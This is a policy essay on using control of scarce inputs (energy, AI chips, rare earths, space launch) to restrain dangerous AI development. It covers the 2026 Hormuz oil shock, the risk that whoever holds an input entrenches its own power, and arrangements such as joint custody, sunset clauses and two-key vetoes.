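Every day of an energy cutoff harms millions of people who have no part in the project. A target that understands this has little reason to give in, because it can expect the holder to relent once pictures from dark hospitals appear. The holder may also lose an export market, and neighbours who share the grid will object. If the holder gives way once, its next threat will be even less convincing.

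Cutting off a single site would avoid these harms. A power company can disconnect one customer in minutes, and the site's backup generators would usually run out of fuel within days. But the company needs the host government's permission, and a government willing to give it could order the site to close. A foreign government willing to bomb the substation could bomb the data centre itself. Campuses that generate their own power have no grid connection to cut, although those that burn gas still depend on a pipeline.

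### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

The closure of the Strait of Hormuz is the largest test yet of an energy chokepoint. Before the war, about 20 million barrels of oil passed through the strait each day. In March 2026 the flow fell to almost nothing, and IEA members agreed to release 400 million barrels from their emergency stocks, the most in the agency's history, according to Business Today's *From 20 mn barrels a day to a trickle* (2026). By April, world oil supply was 12.8 million barrels a day below its February level. Prices briefly reached $144 a barrel, as Schuler reports in *IEA Warns Hormuz Crisis Could Trigger First Global Oil Demand Contraction* (2026).

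The losses continued for months. Shafaq News' *IEA* (2026) reports that the strait was carrying 7.6 million barrels a day in August and that the Gulf had lost 2.8 billion barrels of supply by November, about 27 days of world consumption. The IEA expected the world's bill for imported oil and gas to reach 1.6 trillion dollars in 2026, a quarter more than the year before. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Erstmals wird weltweit mehr gekühlt als geheizt* (2026) reports that supply overtook demand again only in the autumn and that stocks rose by 52 million barrels in October.

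Iran was using the Strait of Hormuz to coerce its enemies, and Hindustan Times' *IEA warns of lasting Hormuz shock, hails India’s clean push* (2026) links to a report that Iran had set seven conditions for reopening it. The crisis therefore doesn't directly test an embargo meant to enforce restraint, but it does show who goes without when energy is scarce. The IEA found that high fuel costs and shortages held back electricity use in Pakistan and Bangladesh. Wholesale prices rose by more than 30 per cent in the European Union and Japan but stayed roughly level in the United States, which has most of the largest AI data centres. World electricity use was on course to grow faster than in 2025, partly because of data centres.

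Even if American electricity prices had doubled, AI developers could probably have paid them. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a data centre at 38 billion dollars per gigawatt of computing equipment. With overheads of 20 per cent, each gigawatt uses about 10.5 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, which costs about 630 million dollars at 60 dollars per megawatt-hour. Doubling that price would add about 8 per cent to the cost of building the site and powering it for five years. The same increase might force a textile mill with thin profits to close. A general shortage therefore tends to stop low-value uses first, and projects that their owners consider vital are among the last to stop.

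The closure has also encouraged companies and governments to build or consider pipelines that could carry another 7 million barrels a day around the strait for about $40 billion, a fortieth of one year's import bill. In an IEA scenario where shipping stays risky for years, the oil that has to pass through Hormuz falls from 20 million barrels a day to 8.5 million in 2030 and less than 2 million in 2035. New pipelines, other suppliers and lower demand all contribute to the fall.

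That scenario is deliberately extreme. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, reports that the agency's main scenarios changed little from the previous year, even though its director thinks the crisis is "turbocharging" the shift to electricity. Most countries are still looking for safer ways to get oil and gas, and only some are planning to use much less. Either response would weaken the strait as a chokepoint within about a decade.

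### The verdict on energy

| Criterion | In late 2026 | Likely trend | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | A few big exporters of oil and gas, but every country makes electricity | More generation at home | Fails |
| No substitute | None for energy itself, several for each fuel and type of power station | Easier as solar panels and batteries spread | Fails for every source that a holder could withhold |
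| Bypass visible | Invisible in most national figures, obvious at large sites | Harder as projects need less energy | Passes for large sites |
| Long build-around time | Almost none for a state that diverts existing power, one to seven years for most new plants | Shorter if factories catch up with orders | Fails |

Energy also fails on separability, except where a government is willing to disconnect a site on its own territory. It is mainly useful for restraint because it helps reveal large projects. Solar power is the hardest source to withhold, but an evader who uses it is especially easy to see, because a solar farm that averages a gigawatt needs about 4 or 5 gigawatts of panels, covering roughly 40 to 100 square kilometres, and many batteries.

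Inspectors can also check owners' declarations against their sites' power use. If an owner declares 100,000 H100 chips, which would draw about 130 megawatts, but the site draws 200, the owner would need to explain the difference. A power draw that matches the declaration is weaker evidence that the declaration is accurate, because an owner who replaced old chips with new ones could do several times as much computing with the same amount of power.

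## What restrains whoever controls the input?

The better an input meets the four criteria, the more power its holder has over others. Energy is a poor chokepoint because nobody can monopolise sunlight, and for the same reason it gives nobody much power over others. If an input has few producers, an excluded country has no other supplier. If it has no substitute, the country can't do without it. And if a bypass is easy to see and takes fifteen years to build, the holder has time to stop it. But the criteria measure only how well a control restrains everyone else, not whether anything stops the holder from carrying out the restricted activity itself.

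Those who control a scarce input have usually exempted themselves from the restraint they impose on others. The Non-Proliferation Treaty accepts five nuclear-armed states and lets them choose which of their facilities inspectors see. The United States has withheld its best chips from China while its own companies used them to train larger AI systems. A company can also control the input. Forethought points out that cheap computing in orbit will probably depend on SpaceX, which owns xAI, a leading AI developer. SpaceX could charge rival AI developers whatever it liked to launch their data centres, or refuse to launch them.

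Exempting whoever controls the input does much more harm when one actor can take an irreversible step for everyone than when the danger grows with the number of actors, as it probably does with nuclear weapons. Suppose each of ten actors has a 2 per cent chance per year of launching a self-replicating probe. Stopping all but the exempt actor lowers the yearly risk from 18 per cent to 2 per cent, but that actor still has a 64 per cent chance of launching one within fifty years.

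### The case against building such a control

Critics of strict chip controls argue that a regime severe enough to work would be as dangerous as the technology it held back. Its managers would need powers to inspect and punish, and because everyone would depend on the input, they could also attach any condition to supplying it. People who chose to control an input to avoid a world government might create one anyway, or give a single country permanent dominance.

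Those who control chokepoints use them for new purposes. According to Fishman, in about a year President Trump imposed sanctions on a Brazilian judge, Colombia's president and several judges of the International Criminal Court. He also threatened to cut off all trade with Spain after it refused to let American forces use its bases during the war with Iran. Each American president this century has imposed sanctions at about twice the rate of his predecessor, although officials of both parties have warned against overusing them.

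Controlling how chips are used intrudes more on users than controlling uranium does, though defenders of chip controls often cite uranium as a precedent. Inspectors can follow uranium to a power station and ignore the people who use the electricity. Computing is itself a general-purpose good, so controlling its uses requires examining what users do with it. No known device blocks only the dangerous computations while keeping all the others private.

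For now, inspectors could watch large data centres and leave phones and home computers alone. But as the computing power needed for a dangerous system fell, they would have to watch smaller and smaller sites, so chip controls would become more intrusive the longer they lasted. Chip controls would be especially dangerous in a country where courts and elections were already losing their ability to restrain the government, because leaders could use the controls to stay in power permanently. Some critics think the result could be worse than extinction if it meant vast suffering that people could not escape.

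### How a temporary lead could become permanent

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how a country might come to dominate without conquering anyone. If AI and robots could do all work, an economy could use its output to make more workers, who would produce more output. Bigger economies would then grow faster. The essay models this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

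Here Y₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. Suppose two economies that don't trade with each other start with 60 and 40 per cent of world output. By the time the larger has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown only 2.5-fold. The larger then has 86 per cent of the total, and 98 per cent once it has grown a hundredfold.

Forethought calls the argument speculative and notes that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth so much. One objection it considers is that countries trade, so a leader with less than half of world output could lose to a bloc of all the others. The most convincing is that followers can copy what the leader invents, which would let them keep up unless the leader made a large, coordinated effort to stop them.

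The inspectors, licences and customs checks needed to restrain a dangerous activity could be used equally well to keep rivals poor. Forethought thinks the most likely way for the leader to outgrow everyone else would be for the United States and its allies to extend their existing controls on AI chips.

The holder's allies might also lose in the end. If 51 of 100 equal economies can exclude the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later exclude the remaining 25. Everyone has some reason to fear this, but according to the essay, a shared ideology or binding promises might persuade a coalition to go ahead.

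Resources from space could make a lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so the country that controlled the solar system's resources would dwarf all the others. According to *how to make the future better*, even a company could turn a temporary technological advantage into permanent material superiority this way without military action. Forethought is less sure that a small lead would be enough. If a country with 60 per cent of world output got only 60 per cent of the new resources, expansion would preserve its lead without increasing it.

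In a podcast episode about American launch dominance, Forethought's Tom Davidson and his former colleague Avi Parrack discuss whether the United States could lock its rivals out of space. Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking American satellites, blinding them with lasers from the ground, or attacking launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the ability to exclude others but choose not to use it. He may be right about the present government, but a long reflection would need every later government to make the same choice. Rivals who doubted that later governments would do so might attack before the United States finished building that ability.

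Phenomenal World (2026) describes a "new form of enclosure" in which control of space infrastructure already excludes most states from decisions about communications, security and climate monitoring. Nobody designed this exclusion to restrain anyone, which suggests that dependence on a few suppliers is enough to produce it.

### When is restraint worth the danger?

Carlsmith takes these dangers seriously but still supports preparing to restrain AI. He first considers an ideal case in which restraint has no side effects. Even then, delay postpones any protection that safe superintelligence might offer against other threats, such as engineered pandemics. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from those threats at roughly 0.1 per cent per year, so a further year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. He thinks this would be easy to achieve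 for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

The danger of concentrated power shortens the delay that is worthwhile. Suppose the first year of delay lowers the risk from AI by 1 percentage point, and each later year achieves nine-tenths as much as the year before. If the only drawback is the 0.1 per cent yearly risk from other threats, delay remains worthwhile for 22 years. If there is also a 0.5 per cent chance each year that the people running the control make their power permanent, and that outcome is equally bad, delay is worthwhile for only five years. Over 200 years, that yearly chance compounds to 63 per cent. These figures are invented, and Carlsmith gives no probability for permanent rule, but they show that a small yearly risk of abuse can outweigh the later benefits of a control.

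Unrestrained development could also concentrate power, since one company or government might get far ahead of the others. Carlsmith notes that even countries that aren't convinced AI could escape human control might join a restraint agreement to stop a rival from gaining military supremacy. So the danger of letting someone control the input has to be compared with the danger of leaving development unrestrained, and nobody can measure either one well.

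He worries much more about some kinds of restraint than others. A company that slows down by itself gains no power over anyone. A domestic regulator gains some, but it doesn't have to build what it regulates, just as the American aviation authority can certify aircraft without building any. He worries most about a single project that develops AI for everyone, or a country that enforces restraint through overwhelming military strength.

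Between rival countries, the power to approve AI systems is hard to separate from the power to build them. A regulator can't judge whether a new system is safe without learning how it works. If the United States submitted its designs to an international body with Chinese staff, it would expect those designs to reach Beijing, and any secret Chinese project could use them. Carlsmith sees no neutral third party that both countries would trust. If the two countries shared all their designs, the leader would give up its advantage, and merging their projects would put all the power in one place.

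### Laws, joint custody and inspection

The simplest way to restrain a holder is through its own laws. American law already limits the president's power to block trade in food, medicine and informational materials. Fishman wants Congress to add areas that the president can't restrict without its approval, and to limit sanctions on treaty allies. Courts can enforce such limits, as the Supreme Court did in February 2026 when it struck down tariffs that Trump imposed under an emergency law. But a legislature can repeal these limits as easily as it passed them, and foreigners who depend on the input can't vote in its elections.

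Under joint custody, several parties own the input or must approve its release. Suppose each of five custodians has an independent 10 per cent chance per decade of wanting to abuse the input, and the same chance of blocking a lawful use for bad reasons.

| Approval needed | Chance that enough custodians support an abuse | Chance that custodians block a lawful use |
|---|---|---|
| One custodian acting alone | 10% | 10% |
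| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring the custodians to agree unanimously gives the best protection against abuse, but it would frustrate lawful users so much that they would soon look for another supplier. A majority rule protects well against abuse without driving lawful users away, as long as the custodians are independent, since five close allies with the same fears might be little better than a single custodian.

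Joint custody also needs physical protection. The country where a plant stands can send soldiers to seize it, whoever legally owns it, so the Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have spread the plants among several countries. Joint control can last, as Britain, Germany and the Netherlands have shown by sharing control of the uranium-enrichment company Urenco since the early 1970s. But all three were already friendly, and none depended on Urenco to restrain the other two.

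Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, making their work transparent and adding sunset clauses, which end a control on a fixed date unless members renew it. A sunset clause lets members peacefully remove an abusive holder, but it also puts the restraint at risk. If a control needs renewal every ten years and each vote has a 90 per cent chance of success, the control has a 66 per cent chance of lasting fifty years and a 14 per cent chance of lasting two hundred.

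Reciprocal inspection lets everyone check the holder as well as the excluded parties. The timing condition is harder to meet for the holder, which already has the input and has no need to build around it. If a forbidden training run takes three months and other countries need six to agree on a response, inspectors could report it on the first day and still be too late. Inspection of a holder therefore works best when the holder has to keep its own stock small, dismantle equipment or leave it where others can reach it, because each of these would make breaking its promise take longer.

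### Two keys held by rivals

A more promising arrangement uses two inputs, both necessary for the restricted activity and each controlled by a different party, so that neither party can carry out the activity without the other's consent. Britain and the United States had something like this between 1959 and 1963, when American Thor missiles were stationed at British bases. A British officer and an American officer each had to turn a key before a missile could be launched with a live warhead. But both countries also had other nuclear weapons, so a veto over the Thor missiles did not allow either country to prevent the other from starting a nuclear war.

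Suppose Country A controls the machines that make AI chips, and Country B controls a material that the chips can't work without. Each can stop the other, or any third country, by withholding its input. If A learned to make the material, B could no longer stop A, but A could still stop B. Each country therefore has a strong reason to learn to make the other's input.

Invented scores make the incentives easier to see. Each country gets 10 points if it alone can carry out the activity and loses 10 if only its rival can. If both can, they race, and each loses 3. Building the other's input takes 1 point off a country's score.

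| | B doesn't build | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A doesn't build** | A 0, B 0 | A −10, B 9 |
| **A builds** | A 9, B −10 | A −4, B −4 |

If B doesn't build, A scores 9 by building and 0 by holding back. If B builds, A scores −4 by building and −10 by holding back. A therefore does better by building in either case, and so does B. Both end up at −4, although they would have scored 0 if both had held back.

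The result changes if both countries believe the activity could kill everyone. Suppose this danger lowers the value of being the only country able to carry it out to −2. A country that builds alone then scores −3, so neither wants to build as long as it expects the other to hold back. Carlsmith's two-country race has the same hopeful pattern. Restraint still depends on trust, because a country that expects its rival to build does better by building too.

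Good monitoring can help supply that trust if the inputs take a long time to copy. But one input may take much longer to copy than the other. If B needs twelve years to copy A's machines but A needs only four to copy B's material, the balance can end after four years. A would then control both inputs, and B would be worse off than if A had never had a reason to copy its material. If B sees this coming, it should use its veto while A still depends on the material. The arrangement could therefore cause a crisis long before either country was ready to break it.

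Stockpiles weaken a veto further. If A needs four years to copy the material and already has three years' supply, a cutoff leaves it without the material for only one year. An outside supplier can end B's veto immediately. So the two inputs should take about equally long to copy, both countries should have small stocks, and no third party should be able to supply either input. Even then, if A and B decide to go ahead together, nobody else can stop them.

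Chip production already depends on several countries, each of which in effect has a veto. According to Forethought, no country could make advanced chips alone without a massive short-term loss of productivity, and the United States would have to repeat much of ASML's work to do so. *how to make the future better* suggests that democracies other than the United States could build up their part of the supply chain, which could strengthen their vetoes, but it warns that such steps might feed an arms race. These vetoes work slowly, because American companies could keep running the chips they already have.

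### The bargain over chips and rare earths

In 2025, the United States and China showed what rivals do with leverage over each other. China's April controls on rare earths won it lower American tariffs. Shortages of these materials affected makers of weapons as well as cars. Raytheon, for example, had to look for another source of a mineral it needs for Tomahawk missiles.

A few months later, Fishman recounts, the US Commerce Department tightened its export-control rules. China responded with a plan to restrict worldwide sales of products containing its rare earths. Washington withdrew its new rules and began to ease its restrictions on Nvidia's advanced AI chips, and China suspended its plan.

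The threat cost China very little, since it earned only about 3.4 billion dollars from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024. Fishman cites an estimate by researchers at the US Geological Survey that if the United States lost 30 per cent of its supply of one rare earth, neodymium, its GDP would fall by 2.2 per cent, or more than 600 billion dollars. That seems too high, because neodymium makes up far less than 0.01 per cent of the American economy, and the production function used earlier, with an elasticity of 0.1, gives a loss of less than 0.03 per cent. The higher figure could be right only if users had almost no way to use less of the metal or replace it. But a few closed factories may lead a government to give in long before anyone knows the effect on GDP.

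China controlled rare earths and the United States controlled chips, and because each badly wanted what the other had, both ended up restricting less. The two inputs constrained different activities. A shortage of Chinese rare-earth magnets stops American car factories within weeks, while AI companies can go on training with the chips they have. China therefore couldn't use its leverage to halt American AI development, and it didn't want to halt its own. Each country could offer the other relief from its restrictions, so they made that trade.

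In 2018, the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American parts, including Qualcomm's chips. The cutoff was so effective that ZTE announced within weeks that its main operations had stopped. But Trump then gave up this leverage as a favour to Xi Jinping, who had asked him to spare the company.

Neither case tests a joint agreement, since neither government was trying to restrain AI for everyone. Fishman blames Washington's low tolerance for economic pain, which other governments might not share, and the United States imposed new chip controls in late 2026. Even so, if two rivals can each hurt the other's ordinary economy, either can demand looser restrictions in exchange for stopping the harm. A restraint agreement would have to keep such threats from affecting its rules on access, and nobody has shown how to do that between great powers.

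### Would a fair control last longer?

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) explains why power over a network tends to provoke resistance. Global finance and communications pass through a small number of hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub can spy on what passes through it or cut others off. Once it does, countries that fear being next try to leave the network, build a different one or find a hub of their own to use in return.

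China has done all three. Fishman describes how the American sanctions on Russia in 2014 persuaded Chinese leaders that they might be next. In 2015 China launched its own system for payments in renminbi, which now has about 1,700 participating institutions in more than 120 countries. The system only needs to be ready if the United States ever cuts China off; it doesn't need to replace the dollar. In 2025 China used the same method against the United States with its rare-earth controls. Friendly countries are preparing too. European governments are paying for their own cloud services because American companies have over 70 per cent of the market, although Washington has never cut Europe off.

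A shared market loses value each time somebody leaves, which gives those who remain another reason to leave. Fishman cites the economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger, who call this a "fragmentation doom loop".

Some people try to escape a control because they want to do what it forbids, and others because they fear that its holder will cut them off unfairly. If the control also bound its holder and guaranteed supply for permitted uses, few buyers except those who wanted the forbidden activity would still have a reason to pay for a rival supply chain.

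The evidence for this is mixed. In the three years after the G7 countries jointly froze Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, the dollar's share of international payments grew at the expense of the euro, the pound and the yen, because users thought those currencies could be used as weapons just as easily. They stayed with the dollar because they had no safer choice, not because they thought it was controlled fairly.

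The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted more than fifty years although it is openly unequal. India refused to join, calling it discriminatory, and later built nuclear weapons. Many members complain that the five recognised nuclear powers haven't kept their promise to disarm. But in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Most members benefit from the treaty because it makes their neighbours less likely to build a bomb, and few of them wanted one anyway. A control on advanced AI or on the resources of space would have to last even though many states would want what it restricted.
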